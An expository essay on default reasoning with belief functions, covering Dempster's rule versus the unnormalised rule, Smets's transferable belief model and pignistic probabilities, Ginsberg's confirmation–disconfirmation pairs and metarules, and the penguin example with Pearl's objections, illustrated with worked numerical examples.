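# Default reasoning with conflicting evidence: Dempster's rule and the transferable belief model

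## Defaults, belief functions and two rules for combining evidence

A default is a rule that holds generally but has exceptions. The textbook example is "birds fly", and another is "the library is open on weekdays". On a Monday morning, someone using the second rule concludes that the library is open, then learns that this Monday is a public holiday and drops the conclusion. They still believe that it is Monday and that the library generally opens on weekdays. Reasoning in which new information can remove an earlier conclusion is called non-monotonic.

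In classical logic, adding a premise never invalidates an earlier conclusion. A conclusion follows from a set of premises when it is true in every situation where all the premises are true. An extra premise can rule out some of those situations but cannot add new ones, so the conclusion still holds in all that remain. For example, "the library is open today" follows from "the library is open every weekday" and "today is a weekday". If we add "the library is closed today", no situation satisfies all three premises, so by the same definition every statement follows from them, including both "open" and "closed". Writing the exception into the rule ("open every weekday except public holidays") does not solve the problem, because strikes, floods and burst pipes are exceptions too. The list has no natural end, and until we have ruled out every exception on it, we cannot conclude that the library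 is open today.

Giving evidence numerical weights avoids the need to delete a premise. Suppose the reader gives the default a weight of 0.9 instead of certainty, and treats the news of the holiday as a second piece of evidence, pointing to "closed". The reader can keep both pieces of evidence, although they conflict, and use a rule of combination to determine how much belief in "open" is left. The theory of belief functions provides such rules.

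That theory began in statistics. In the late 1960s Arthur Dempster, a statistician at Harvard, was working on a disputed method of R. A. Fisher's for getting probabilities from data without prior probabilities. His series of articles, of which the one from 1967 is the usual reference, replaced the single probability of a hypothesis with a lower and an upper one. Glenn Shafer, then a doctoral student, began studying the articles intensively in 1971. The idea, as Shafer recalls in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), was to reserve the word "probability" for objective chances and use Dempster's calculus for degrees of belief. Shafer published his book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* in 1976. The third founder is Philippe Smets of the Université Libre de Bruxelles. *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty*, Smets's annotated list of his own work, includes a 1978 doctoral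 thesis on medical diagnosis and, from 1990 on, several papers on default reasoning, the earliest with Yen-Teh Hsia. In between, Smets developed his own reading of belief functions, the transferable belief model (TBM).

Many people call the whole field "Dempster–Shafer theory". In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, Smets (2000) disliked the label because it lumps together several models that behave differently once new evidence arrives, and he blamed it for much of the confusion in the literature.

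### Masses, belief and plausibility

A frame, written Ω, is a finite set of mutually exclusive possibilities. A mass function m spreads a total weight of 1 over the subsets of Ω. The weight m(A) supports the claim that the truth lies in A, but no narrower claim.

A murder case in *Theory of belief functions* (Denœux, 2010) shows why assigning mass to sets of possibilities is useful. There are three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A witness saw the murderer leave in the dark and can say only that it was a man, but the witness is drunk 20 per cent of the time. So m({Peter, John}) = 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 goes to the whole frame, {Peter, John, Mary}, rather than to Mary alone, because a drunk witness's testimony is not evidence of anything. The 0.8 is not split into 0.4 for Peter and 0.4 for John, because nothing in the testimony distinguishes the two men.

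Two further quantities summarise a mass function. The belief in A is the mass that implies A, and the plausibility of A is the mass compatible with A:

bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all non-empty B contained in A

pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all B that overlap A

Peter alone has belief 0, because no evidence points to him specifically, and plausibility 1, because no evidence clears him. Mary has belief 0 and plausibility 0.2. "Peter or John" has belief 0.8 and plausibility 1. If all the mass is on single possibilities, belief and plausibility are equal and the mass function is an ordinary probability distribution.

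At the other extreme, all the mass is on Ω, which represents complete ignorance. Smets argues that no other assignment can represent it. Someone holds three slips of paper labelled A, B and C, and knows only that exactly one carries a true proposition. By symmetry, each slip gets the same belief α. There is also no reason to believe "A or B" any more or less than C, so "A or B" gets α as well. But the belief in "A or B" must be at least the sum of the beliefs in A and in B, which is 2α, so α = 0. A probability distribution cannot satisfy these conditions, because its values for the three slips must add up to 1.

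Defaults are built from simple support functions, which give weight w to one proposition and the remaining 1 − w to the whole frame. Shafer took this as the form of the most elementary evidence, a single witness of limited reliability, and traced the idea to George Hooper, a bishop who published rules for combining testimony in 1699. As a default of weight 0.9, "The library is open on weekdays" puts 0.9 on "open", 0.1 on {open, closed} and nothing on "closed". The 0.1 is the part of the reader's belief that the default leaves uncommitted, not an estimate of how often the library is closed.

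Where do weights such as 0.8 come from? Often from discounting, which means moving a fraction α of a source's mass to the whole frame because the source may be unreliable. Denœux derives the operation from two assumptions: with probability 1 − α the source is reliable, and the listener adopts its mass function as it stands; with probability α it is unreliable, and the listener knows nothing. The result is

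m′(A) = (1 − α) m(A) for every A other than Ω, and m′(Ω) = (1 − α) m(Ω) + α.

If a witness says without qualification that a car was red, discounting the statement at α = 0.2 gives a simple support function of weight 0.8 for "red".

Conditioning covers the case in which somebody learns for certain that the truth lies in a set B. Each mass m(C) moves to the part of C that is still possible:

m(A | B) = Σ m(C), over all C with C ∩ B = A

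The transferable belief model takes its name from this transfer. In the murder case, suppose the police learn that the murderer is blond and that only John and Mary are blond. The 0.8 that the testimony placed on {Peter, John} moves to John alone, though the witness never mentioned him, and the 0.2 on the frame moves to {John, Mary}.

Suppose instead the police learn that the murderer is a woman. The sets {Peter, John} and {Mary} have nothing in common, so the 0.8 moves to the empty set. Unnormalised conditioning leaves it there and gives Mary a mass of 0.2. Normalised conditioning discards the 0.8 and divides the rest by 1 − 0.8, which raises Mary's mass to 1. Smets (2013), in *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model*, a paper that dates from 1992, shows that in general conditioning on B adds bel(not B), the earlier belief that B was false, to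 the mass on the empty set. A default of weight 0.9 therefore produces a conflict of 0.9 when it meets an exception that is certain, and defaults with higher weights produce larger conflicts when they fail.

### Combining two witnesses

Most evidence is less than certain, so the theory needs a way to combine two mass functions, m₁ and m₂. The unnormalised rule intersects every set that has mass under m₁ with every set that has mass under m₂, and multiplies the masses:

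m∩(A) = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C), over all B and C with B ∩ C = A

Incompatible sets have an empty intersection, and their product goes to the empty set. The total that collects there is the conflict, κ = m∩(∅). Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the rest:

m⊕(A) = m∩(A) / (1 − κ) for every non-empty A, and m⊕(∅) = 0

(Anyone who goes on to Smets's own papers should know that he often uses the name "Dempster's rule" for the version without the division. Most other writers keep it for the version with the division.)

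Suppose one witness supports "red" with weight 0.8 and another supports "not red" with weight 0.5, on the frame {red, not red}. Multiplying their masses pairwise gives four products.

| | Not red: 0.5 | Whole frame: 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Red: 0.8** | empty set: 0.4 | red: 0.4 |
| **Whole frame: 0.2** | not red: 0.1 | whole frame: 0.1 |

So κ = 0.4. Dempster's rule divides the other three masses by 0.6.

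| Set | Unnormalised rule | Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0.4 | 0 |
| Red | 0.4 | 0.667 |
| Not red | 0.1 | 0.167 |
| Whole frame | 0.1 | 0.167 |

Under the unnormalised rule "red" has belief 0.4 and plausibility 0.5; under Dempster's rule, 0.667 and 0.833.

Shafer (2016), in *Probability judgement*, explains why Dempster's rule multiplies and divides with the example of two friends, Betty and Sally, each of whom he considers reliable with probability 0.9. If both independently report that a tree limb fell on his car, the report can be false only if neither is reliable, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. His belief that the limb fell is therefore 0.99. Now suppose that Betty says a limb fell and Sally says none did. They cannot both be reliable, so either only Betty is (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), only Sally is (also 0.09), or neither is (0.01). Conditioning on these three possibilities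 means dividing each probability by their sum, 0.19, which gives 9/19, 9/19 and 1/19. Shafer therefore has a belief of 9/19 that the limb fell and 9/19 that it did not.

Dempster's rule gives those same numbers, with κ = 0.81. Dividing by 1 − κ is ordinary conditional probability, applied to the reliability of the witnesses rather than to the limb. Nothing about it seems odd to me, as long as the original 0.9s were sound.

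The same arithmetic makes a default give way. For a weight w₁ on a proposition and a weight w₂ on its negation, Dempster's rule leaves the proposition with a belief of

w₁(1 − w₂) / (1 − w₁w₂).

If the library's weekday rule gives "open" a weight of 0.9 and a notice about the holiday gives "closed" a weight of 0.99, Dempster's rule lowers belief in "open" from 0.9 to 0.083 and sets belief in "closed" at 0.908. The conclusion that the library is open is withdrawn while both pieces of evidence stay in the calculation, which is impossible in classical logic. But the formula is symmetric, so swapping the two weights swaps the results, and the library comes out open. Dempster's rule does not make a more specific rule override a more general one. Anyone who wants that has to build it into the weights or the frame, and the standard test of whether they have succeeded is the penguin, a bird that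 does not fly.

According to Denœux, both rules require that the pieces of evidence be independent and that both sources be reliable, so any doubt about a source must be accounted for beforehand by discounting. Evidence that meets the independence condition is usually called "distinct", a concept Smets himself described as ill-defined. Independence matters a good deal because neither rule prevents the same evidence from being counted twice. For example, combining the 0.8 for "red" with a copy of itself raises belief in "red" to 0.96 without any new information.

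Shafer himself warns against multiplying the unreliabilities of witnesses whose errors have a common cause. In his example, Betty and Sally both say they heard a burglar in the house, but both might have heard a dog. He recommends including the dog explicitly in the frame, which leaves three independent items: the evidence about the dog, Betty's reliability and Sally's reliability. The same mistake is easy to make with defaults, since two rules of thumb often rest on one body of experience.

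### Believing and betting

A belief of 0.4 and a plausibility of 0.5 do not determine how much a gambler should pay for a ticket on "red". The TBM therefore separates two levels. At the credal level (from the Latin for "I believe"), a person represents beliefs with a belief function and updates them. At the pignistic level (from the Latin for a wager), the person turns the belief function into a probability distribution in order to act. Smets accepted the Bayesian argument that coherent bets require probabilities, but rejected the further claim that the probabilities used for betting must also be what the person believes.

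The conversion shares each mass equally among the members of its set and then divides by whatever mass is not on the empty set:

BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / (|A| × (1 − m(∅))), over all A that contain x

Here |A| is the number of members of A. Under the unnormalised rule, "red" gets all of the 0.4 on "red" and half of the 0.1 on the two-member frame, for a total of 0.45. Dividing this by 0.6 gives a pignistic probability of 0.75.

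One of Smets's examples shows how the levels differ. A witness of reliability 0.7 says that a killer is male. A Bayesian who starts from even odds on the killer's sex arrives at 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. In the TBM, the belief that the killer is male is 0.7, because only that much comes from the testimony. The pignistic probability on the frame {male, female} is also 0.85. Both approaches therefore lead to the same bet, but the extra 0.15 is part of the Bayesian's belief, whereas in the TBM it arises only from having to bet.

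*Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (Smets, 2013), a paper from 1990, derives the equal shares from axioms. The later account of the TBM illustrates the central axiom with an everyday example. Two friends toss a fair coin, and the winner will visit tonight. The host, who wants to buy the right drink, can work out betting probabilities for each friend's order and average them, or average the two belief functions first and convert the result. It seems reasonable to require the same answer either way. Only the equal split meets this requirement along with two milder ones: relabelling the possibilities changes nothing, and impossible events get probability zero.

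The standard complaint is that the answer depends on how finely one divides the frame. If one splits "not red" into "green" and "blue", the uncommitted 0.1 is shared among three colours instead of two, and the pignistic probability of "red" falls from 0.75 to 0.722 without any new evidence about the car. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of the available methods, counts this as an obvious drawback, one the TBM shares with the old principle of giving equal probabilities to cases one cannot tell apart.

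Smets replied that the bettor must first choose a betting frame, the set of options on which separate stakes are possible. In his example, a guard at a power plant knows nothing about two circuits. One has two possible states, to which the guard assigns probability 1/2 each, and the other has three, which get 1/3 each. The guard then learns from the manual that the first state of one circuit occurs exactly when the first state of the other does. Smets leaves the probabilities at 1/2 and 1/3, because the guard's belief in both states is 0, as it should be for equivalent propositions, and only the betting frames differ. This is defensible as long as the guard bets on one frame at a time. A guard who bought a ticket on the first state at 1/2 and sold one on its equivalent at 1/3 would lose 1/6 whatever happened. The choice of frame therefore commits the bettor, and the figure of 0.75 for "red"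 applies only to the frame {red, not red}.

### What the division changes

The definition of Dempster's rule, read from right to left, gives the relation between the two rules. For every non-empty set A,

m∩(A) = (1 − κ) × m⊕(A).

In the two-witness example, each unnormalized mass on a non-empty set is 0.6 times the normalized mass (0.4 = 0.6 × 0.667 and 0.1 = 0.6 × 0.167). Belief and plausibility are sums of these masses, so they scale by the same factor, and the two rules always rank propositions in the same order.

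The two rules also lead to the same bets. With the unnormalised masses in the pignistic formula, each numerator is (1 − κ) times Dempster's mass and the denominator contains 1 − m(∅), which equals 1 − κ, so the factors cancel. Dempster's masses put nothing on the empty set, so the formula only splits each set's mass equally among its members. This gives 0.667 plus half of 0.167, or 0.75, as before.

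With longer chains of evidence, normalising after every step gives the same result as normalising once at the end, because multiplying one input's non-empty masses by a constant multiplies the non-empty output by the same constant. If a third witness supports "red" with weight 0.5, the unnormalised masses become 0.45 on "red", 0.05 on "not red", 0.05 on the frame and 0.45 on the empty set. Dividing the non-empty masses by 0.55 gives 0.818, 0.091 and 0.091, the same numbers as applying Dempster's rule twice. The conflict has grown from 0.4 to 0.45 even though the third witness agreed with the majority. Under the unnormalised rule, conflict can never decrease, and Denœux remarks that normalisation often becomes necessary when there are many sources.

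The division removes the record of the conflict. Masses of 0.667, 0.167 and 0.167 might come from two witnesses who contradicted each other, or from a single source who reported exactly those weights. Dempster's rule gives the same result in both cases, while the unnormalised rule puts 0.4 on the empty set in the first case and nothing in the second. Smets wanted to keep that number because a large conflict is itself information about the evidence. Keeping it makes no difference to someone who only wants to know how to bet, but it matters to someone who accepts a proposition once its belief passes a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, "red" passes under Dempster's rule and fails under the unnormalised one.

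The agreement on bets depends on the denominator in the pignistic formula, which the story of the two friends does not fully justify. Averaging before or after conversion gives the same answer only when both belief functions carry the same conflict. For example, if one puts all its mass on "red" and the other puts 0.5 on "not red" and 0.5 on the empty set, their pignistic probabilities for "red" are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Averaging the masses first gives 0.5 for "red", 0.25 for "not red" and 0.25 for the empty set, which converts to a pignistic probability of 0.667 for "red". The axiom justifies the equal split among the members of a set. Dividing by 1 − m(∅) is a separate decision to ignore the conflict when betting. Dempster's rule ignores the conflict in the same way, but earlier, when the evidence is combined.

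Discounting, by contrast, does change the bets. If we discount the witness for "red" by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, the conflict drops to 0.3 and the pignistic probability of "red" falls from 0.75 to 0.571.

Dempster's rule is undefined when one witness supports "red" with weight 1 and the other supports "not red" with weight 1, because κ = 1 and the rule then divides zero by zero. The unnormalised rule gives m(∅) = 1, which Smets interprets as complete contradiction. On his reading, the evidence justifies no support for either side, and the person holding it should discount or drop the less reliable witness. But the pignistic formula also has a zero denominator in this case, so neither rule gives probabilities for betting.

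Just short of that point, Dempster's rule does give answers, but they are very sensitive to small changes in the weights. If two opposed witnesses each have a weight of 0.999, the belief in "red" is almost exactly one half. Raising the weight for "red" to 0.9999 increases that belief to 0.91. Nearly all the mass has gone to the empty set, so the result depends on the ratio between the small doubts left about the two witnesses, 0.001 and 0.0001. Few people could estimate such small numbers to within a factor of ten.

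## Ginsberg's rule system: defaults as pairs of numbers

The several logics for defaults available in the early 1980s all treated a statement as true, false or undecided. Rich (1983) argued in *Default Reasoning as Likelihood Reasoning* that a default is a claim about what is likely and should carry a number. Rich used the "certainty factors" of MYCIN, a medical expert system that gave each statement a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). For example, "birds fly" gets a factor of 0.9, so the statement that a bird called Tweety flies also gets 0.9. But a single number cannot distinguish missing evidence from balanced evidence, since a factor of 0 may mean either that nobody knows anything about Tweety or that there is plenty of evidence and it cancels out.

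Ginsberg (1984), in *Non-Monotonic Reasoning Using Dempster's Rule*, kept Rich's idea but replaced the single factor with a range of probabilities. Each statement has a pair (a b), where a is how far the evidence confirms the statement, b is how far it disconfirms it, and a + b is at most 1. "Birds fly" might have the pair (0.9 0.02), which represents the range from 0.9 to 0.98. Complete ignorance is (0 0), and perfectly balanced evidence might be (0.5 0.5).

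Such a pair is a mass function on the frame {true, false}. It puts a on "true", b on "false" and the remaining 1 − a − b on the whole frame, so the statement has belief a and plausibility 1 − b. For two pairs (a b) and (c d), the conflict is κ = ad + bc, and Dempster's rule becomes

confirmation = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − c) / (1 − κ)

disconfirmation = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − d) / (1 − κ)

The product (1 − a)(1 − c) is the mass left when neither item confirms the statement. None of that mass is in conflict, because a conflict needs one item for the statement and one against it. Dividing the product by 1 − κ rescales it, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the new confirmation.

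If Tweety is certainly a bird, "Tweety flies" gets the rule's full pair, (0.9 0.02). If the evidence confirms that Tweety is a bird only to degree 0.8, it is natural to multiply both numbers by 0.8, which gives (0.72 0.016) and leaves more belief uncommitted. This is discounting again, applied to a doubtful premise instead of a doubtful witness.

The pair applies to the rule's conclusion, given the premise, and is not the truth value of the sentence "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies". Ginsberg (2013) explains the difference in *Implementing Probabilistic Reasoning*, a workshop paper from 1985. In logic, an if-then sentence is true whenever its premise is false. Suppose a garden holds 10 birds, 5 of which fly, and 90 other animals. The if-then sentence is true of 95 of the 100 animals, although only half the birds fly. Attaching the pair to the conclusion excludes the other 90 animals from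 the calculation.

### Where the numbers come from

A panel at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence argued over whether non-monotonic reasoning should use probabilities. The two sides disagreed about whether the necessary numbers were available, and neither offered much support for its view. In a second paper from 1985, *Does Probability Have a Place in Non-monotonic Reasoning?*, Ginsberg sympathised with the doubters about the initial probabilities that Bayesian methods need. Using a range avoids the problem, because someone without data can start with the range 0 to 1, which rules out no value.

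Data narrows the range. If a default has been tested t times and held s times, the estimate is s/t. The width of the range around it depends on t and on a parameter that Ginsberg calls gullibility, which is roughly the acceptable chance of being misled by an unlucky sample. If gullibility is zero, the range is 0 to 1 however much data there is. Otherwise, the width can be calculated with either Chebyshev's inequality or the normal approximation to the binomial distribution. The table uses the normal approximation with a gullibility of 0.1, split evenly between the two ends of the range.

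| Birds observed | Birds that flew | Range | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.74 to 1 | (0.74 0) |
| 100 | 90 | 0.85 to 0.95 | (0.85 0.05) |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.895 to 0.905 | (0.895 0.095) |

The calculation also runs backwards. On the same assumptions, (0.9 0.02) corresponds to about 95 birds, of which about 90 flew.

This is a reasonable way to get a range, but it works poorly with Dempster's rule. If two separate samples of 100 birds each contain 90 fliers, pooling them gives 180 fliers in 200, and the range should narrow to about 0.87 to 0.93. Dempster's rule applied to (0.85 0.05) twice gives (0.975 0.014), a range from 0.975 to 0.986, which excludes the 90 per cent found in both samples. The rule treats each pair as a separate reason to think that Tweety flies, so two pairs give stronger support than one, but two estimates of the same frequency do not reinforce each other in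 that way. Anyone using Ginsberg's ranges should therefore pool the counts before converting them to a pair.

### Withdrawing a conclusion

Suppose "Tweety flies" has the pair (0.9 0.02) and a neighbour reports seeing Tweety with a broken wing. If the report has the pair (0 0.8), the conflict is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the combined pair is (0.643 0.3). Confirmation falls from 0.9 to 0.643, much as belief in "open" fell in the library example. A system that acts only on statements confirmed to at least 0.8 would then stop treating "Tweety flies" as true.

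If the neighbour was looking at a different bird, Ginsberg's system can remove the report, because the combination has an inverse. To combine two pairs, the system multiplies 1 − a, 1 − b and the uncommitted 1 − a − b each by its counterpart in the other pair, then rescales the three products so that the first plus the second minus the third equals 1. To remove an item, it divides instead of multiplying.

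For (0.643 0.3), the three quantities are 0.357, 0.7 and 0.057. For the neighbour's report, they are 1, 0.2 and 0.2. Division gives 0.357, 3.5 and 0.286, and rescaling turns these into 0.1, 0.98 and 0.08, which correspond to the original pair (0.9 0.02). The order of the evidence doesn't matter, so the same procedure would remove the report even if ten other items had come in since, without changing their contributions.

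Ginsberg needed the inverse to update conclusions when a rule's premise changed. His program ran inside MRS, a tool for building expert systems that about twenty research groups were using. One of its methods was forward chaining, which works out the consequences of each new fact as it comes in. Suppose Tweety is at first a bird only to degree 0.8, so the bird rule has contributed (0.72 0.016) to "Tweety flies", and then a better look makes it certain that Tweety is a bird. The rule should now contribute (0.9 0.02). Overwriting the stored value with that pair would lose the evidence from the broken wing. Combining the pair with the stored value would count the same rule twice, giving (0.971 0.007) even with no other evidence. The system has to use the inverse to remove the old contribution before it combines in the new one. As Ginsberg points out, it therefore needs a list of the rules it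 has already applied and the values their premises had at the time.

An item of evidence that is certain cannot be removed once it has been combined with others. Combining any pair with (1 0) gives (1 0), unless the other pair is (0 1), in which case the rule is undefined. Since (0.9 0.02), (0.3 0.6) and (0 0) all become (1 0), the original pair cannot be recovered from the result. Removing the certain item would mean dividing by 1 − 1 = 0. A system that might have to retract such an item must therefore store the separate contributions and recombine those that remain.

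The same difficulty affects every pair that adds up to 1. Combining (0.7 0.3) with either (0.5 0) or (0.6 0.2) gives (0.824 0.176). The uncommitted mass has dropped to zero and cannot be recovered. Defaults learned from very large samples have pairs that add up to almost 1, as the last row of the table shows, and retracting them depends on a small uncommitted mass that rounding can easily erase.

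### Stopping early

Ginsberg also argued that numbers could make default reasoning faster. A conventional system of the time concluded that Tweety flies only after trying and failing to prove that Tweety cannot fly. But no general procedure can always tell that a proof does not exist, so the search could be very slow or never end. A system that uses pairs of numbers can draw the conclusion immediately and give it a value that marks it as open to revision. Ginsberg did not claim that this replaces truth maintenance, the record of which conclusions depend on which, because the system still has to identify what to recalculate.

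Two cutoffs shorten the search. With the first, the system skips any inference that would change the answer by less than a set amount. For example, someone planning a beach party in southern California need not think about rain. With the second, the system accepts a statement once its confirmation is high enough and stops looking for reasons against it.

Both cutoffs have drawbacks. If the system skips every contribution below 0.1, it will ignore twenty independent items of (0.05 0), which together would confirm the statement to 0.64. The second cutoff makes the result depend on the order in which the rules are applied. In Ginsberg's example, a bird rule has the value (0.7 0) and an ostrich rule has (0 1), so a system that stops after the bird rule will conclude that an ostrich may well fly. Rich had criticised the existing default logics for letting whichever conclusion came first block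 the other. Early stopping brings that problem back, although Dempster's rule gives the same result in any order.

Ginsberg says that without the cutoffs, a system that considers everything is no more efficient than the conventional ones. In his tests, the pairs slowed ordinary monotonic reasoning by perhaps 5 per cent. Nobody had yet built a large non-monotonic system both with and without probabilities and compared the two, which he called the most important experiment still to do. In 1985, then, he argued that the numbers could be obtained and added little computation, but left open whether they led to better conclusions.

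### Ostriches and metarules

We can add an ostrich rule to the bird rule, which again has the pair (0.9 0.02). If the ostrich rule is hard, with the pair (0 1), then "Sandy flies" gets (0 1) for an ostrich called Sandy. The bird rule doesn't affect the result, because certainty overrides any uncertain evidence.

Few rules about animals deserve certainty, so suppose the ostrich rule carries (0 0.95). The conflict is now 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and Dempster's rule gives

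confirmation = 1 − 0.1 / 0.145 = 0.31

disconfirmation = 1 − (0.98 × 0.05) / 0.145 = 0.66

The ostrich rule alone provides no confirmation that Sandy flies. All of the 0.31 comes from the bird rule, although whoever wrote the ostrich rule already knew that ostriches are birds. The ostrich rule would need a disconfirmation of about 0.994 to bring the confirmation down to 0.05.

The problem gets worse if the system has a second general rule, "feathered animals fly", also with (0.9 0.02). This rule adds almost no information, since the feathered animals are the birds. But combining it with the other two rules changes the pair for "Sandy flies" from (0.31 0.66) to (0.83 0.17), which favors the conclusion that the ostrich flies.

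Rich had encountered the ostrich problem with certainty factors and handled it in two ways. The system could detect that the ostrich rule is a special case of the bird rule and let it override the bird rule. Whoever wrote the rules could also give each more specific rule a higher factor than any general rule it contradicts, so that picking the higher number meant picking the more specific rule. The second method does not carry over to Dempster's rule, which combines the two numbers instead of choosing one. Weights of 0.9 for the bird rule and 0.95 for the ostrich rule satisfy Rich's condition, but combining them still gives 0.31 support to the conclusion that the ostrich flies.

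Ginsberg's answer was the metarule, a rule about which rules to use. The system should never apply a rule to a set when a corresponding rule exists for a subset, according to *A Model for Non-Monotonic Reasoning Using Dempster's Rule*, a 1990 paper (Deutsch-McLeish, 2013). MRS suited this approach well because its users could already enter facts about how to reason, and MRS consulted those facts before trying to prove anything.

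For Sandy, the system finds two rules about flying whose premises hold. It checks whether one premise describes a subclass of the other, finds that all ostriches are birds, and switches off the bird rule for this question, so "Sandy flies" gets the ostrich rule's (0 0.95). The bird rule stays in force for Tweety, and a rule that birds lay eggs still applies to Sandy because no ostrich rule about eggs displaces it. If the system later learns that Tweety is also an ostrich, it can use the inverse to remove the bird rule's (0.9 0.02) from "Tweety flies" and then put in the ostrich rule's (0 0.95).

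Probability theory supports the metarule here. *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability* (Grosof, 2013), a paper from 1985, studied pairs that add up to 1. For these, Dempster's rule amounts to multiplying likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false. Multiplying them is valid when the items of evidence are independent of each other both given that the statement is true and given that it is false. With (0.9 0.1) for birds and (0.05 0.95) for ostriches, the rule multiplies odds of 9 to 1 by odds of 1 to 19, which gives a probability of 0.32 that Sandy flies. But these two items are not independent in this way, because an ostrich is certain to be a bird whether it flies or not. Once we know that Sandy is an ostrich, learning that Sandy is a bird has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability should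 stay at 0.05.

Deutsch-McLeish reaches the same conclusion about penguins. The probability that something flies given that it is a penguin and a bird equals the probability that it flies given that it is a penguin. The metarule gives the same answer because it uses only the penguin rule. On this account, the leak comes from combining evidence that is not distinct. Deutsch-McLeish adds that we can't infer anything about how often penguins fly from statistics about birds in general.

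The metarule settles the ostrich case without needing Dempster's rule, which is useful when neither class contains the other. In another of Rich's examples, Sandy is a pet ostrich, birds are generally not tame (0.8) and pets generally are (0.95). Rich's system keeps only the higher number, so Sandy is tame with a factor of 0.95. With the pairs (0 0.8) and (0.95 0), Dempster's rule gives (0.79 0.17), which keeps some doubt because Sandy is a bird.

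The division of labour fails when the system is unsure which class an animal belongs to. Suppose a distant bird is an ostrich with probability 0.6 and some other bird with probability 0.4. The ostrich rule then contributes 0.6 × (0 0.95) = (0 0.57). If the metarule switches off the bird rule, "it flies" stays at (0 0.57), with no confirmation despite the 0.4 chance that this is an ordinary bird. If the bird rule stays on, Dempster's rule gives (0.79 0.13), which gives too little weight to the chance that the bird is an ostrich. A weighted average that uses the ostrich rule in one case and the bird rule in the other gives (0.36 0.58), which seems about right. Neither setting of the metarule comes near this result, because a metarule can only turn a rule on or off.

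In *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, the UCLA computer scientist Judea Pearl objected to encoding if-then rules as belief functions. He regarded metarules as programming fixes. The example of the uncertain ostrich partly supports this view. The metarule gives the right answer when the class is certain, but it relies on a list of subclasses kept outside the theory of evidence, and the theory offers no way to apply the metarule by degrees.

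## The penguin example and Pearl's objections

The usual test case for defaults about subclasses is a penguin called Tweety. *Default Reasoning and the Transferable Belief Model*, a 1990 paper by Smets and Hsia (2013), describes how users of Dempster's rule had sometimes encoded it. The frame consists of the eight possible combinations of answers to three questions: is Tweety a bird, is Tweety a penguin, and does Tweety fly? "Birds fly" becomes the material implication "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies", which is false only if Tweety is a bird that does not fly. The default puts a mass of 0.9 on the set of six combinations where the implication is true and 0.1 on the whole frame. Similarly, "penguins do not fly" puts 0.95 on the set of six combinations without a flying penguin. "Penguins are birds" has no exceptions, so it gets a mass of 1.

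This works for a bird we know nothing else about, and gives a belief of 0.9 that it flies. Once we learn that Tweety is a penguin, only two combinations remain, a penguin that flies and one that doesn't. The bird rule puts 0.9 on the first, and the penguin rule puts 0.95 on the second. As with Ginsberg's ostrich, the conflict is 0.855, so Dempster's rule divides the other masses by 0.145. The last column gives the answer people expect, which comes from the penguin rule alone.

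| Tweety | Mass before division | Dempster's rule | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | 0.045 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Does not fly | 0.095 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Undecided | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

To see what these beliefs depend on, we can rewrite the formula from the library example with ε₁ for the mass that the penguin rule leaves uncommitted (0.05 here) and ε₂ for the mass that the bird rule leaves uncommitted (0.1):

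bel(flies) = ε₁(1 − ε₂) / (ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₁ε₂)

bel(does not fly) = ε₂(1 − ε₁) / (ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₁ε₂)

When both are small, the first is close to ε₁ / (ε₁ + ε₂), so only their ratio matters.

| Bird rule | Penguin rule | Belief that Tweety flies | Belief that Tweety does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.16 |

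As ε₂ shrinks towards zero, the belief that the penguin flies approaches 1 whatever the value of ε₁. Pearl called this paradoxical in a 1988 book. Deutsch-McLeish was less troubled, arguing that if every bird flies, then penguins do too, and that in practice flying penguins are much rarer than flightless birds, so ε₁ should be smaller than ε₂. The first row of the table is such a case, and its result is tolerable. But somebody who raises the bird rule from 0.9 to 0.99 after watching many sparrows has learned nothing about penguins, yet the last row shows that this change increases the belief that Tweety flies.

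The rule that penguins are birds also has no effect on the result if we have already been told that Tweety is a bird, because the calculation uses the rule only to infer that. If we replace it with "all birds are penguins", birds become the narrower class, so the bird rule should take precedence. The belief that Tweety flies should then be 0.9, but the calculation still gives 0.31.

### Pearl's diagnosis

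Shenoy and Biswas (1990) edited an issue of the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning* on belief functions. They invited position papers from Shafer and Pearl and printed both without peer review. Pearl based much of his paper on a distinction between knowledge, which concerns how things generally go ("birds fly"), and evidence, which concerns what actually happened ("Tweety is a bird").

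"All penguins are birds" can be read as knowledge or as evidence. As knowledge, it restricts the admissible probability distributions to those in which every penguin is a bird, so Tweety, who is both, has the same chance of flying as penguins in general. As evidence about Tweety, it rules out only that Tweety is a penguin but not a bird. Somebody who already knows that Tweety is both a penguin and a bird learns nothing from this, and the probability that Tweety flies could be anything from 0 to 1, because the penguins that are birds might be an atypical minority of penguins. According to Pearl, belief functions allow only the second reading, because they turn every statement into a mass function about the case at hand.

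Pearl also interpreted the numbers in a way that makes the trouble easier to follow. In his interpretation, a random draw decides which sentences serve as axioms. The draw includes "If Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies" with probability 0.9 and the penguin sentence with probability 0.95, and we discard any draw that contradicts itself. The belief in a statement is then the probability that the drawn axioms are enough to prove it, which Pearl called the "probability of provability". Because classical logic applies within each draw, every inference it allows from an if-then sentence still holds, but with reduced weight.

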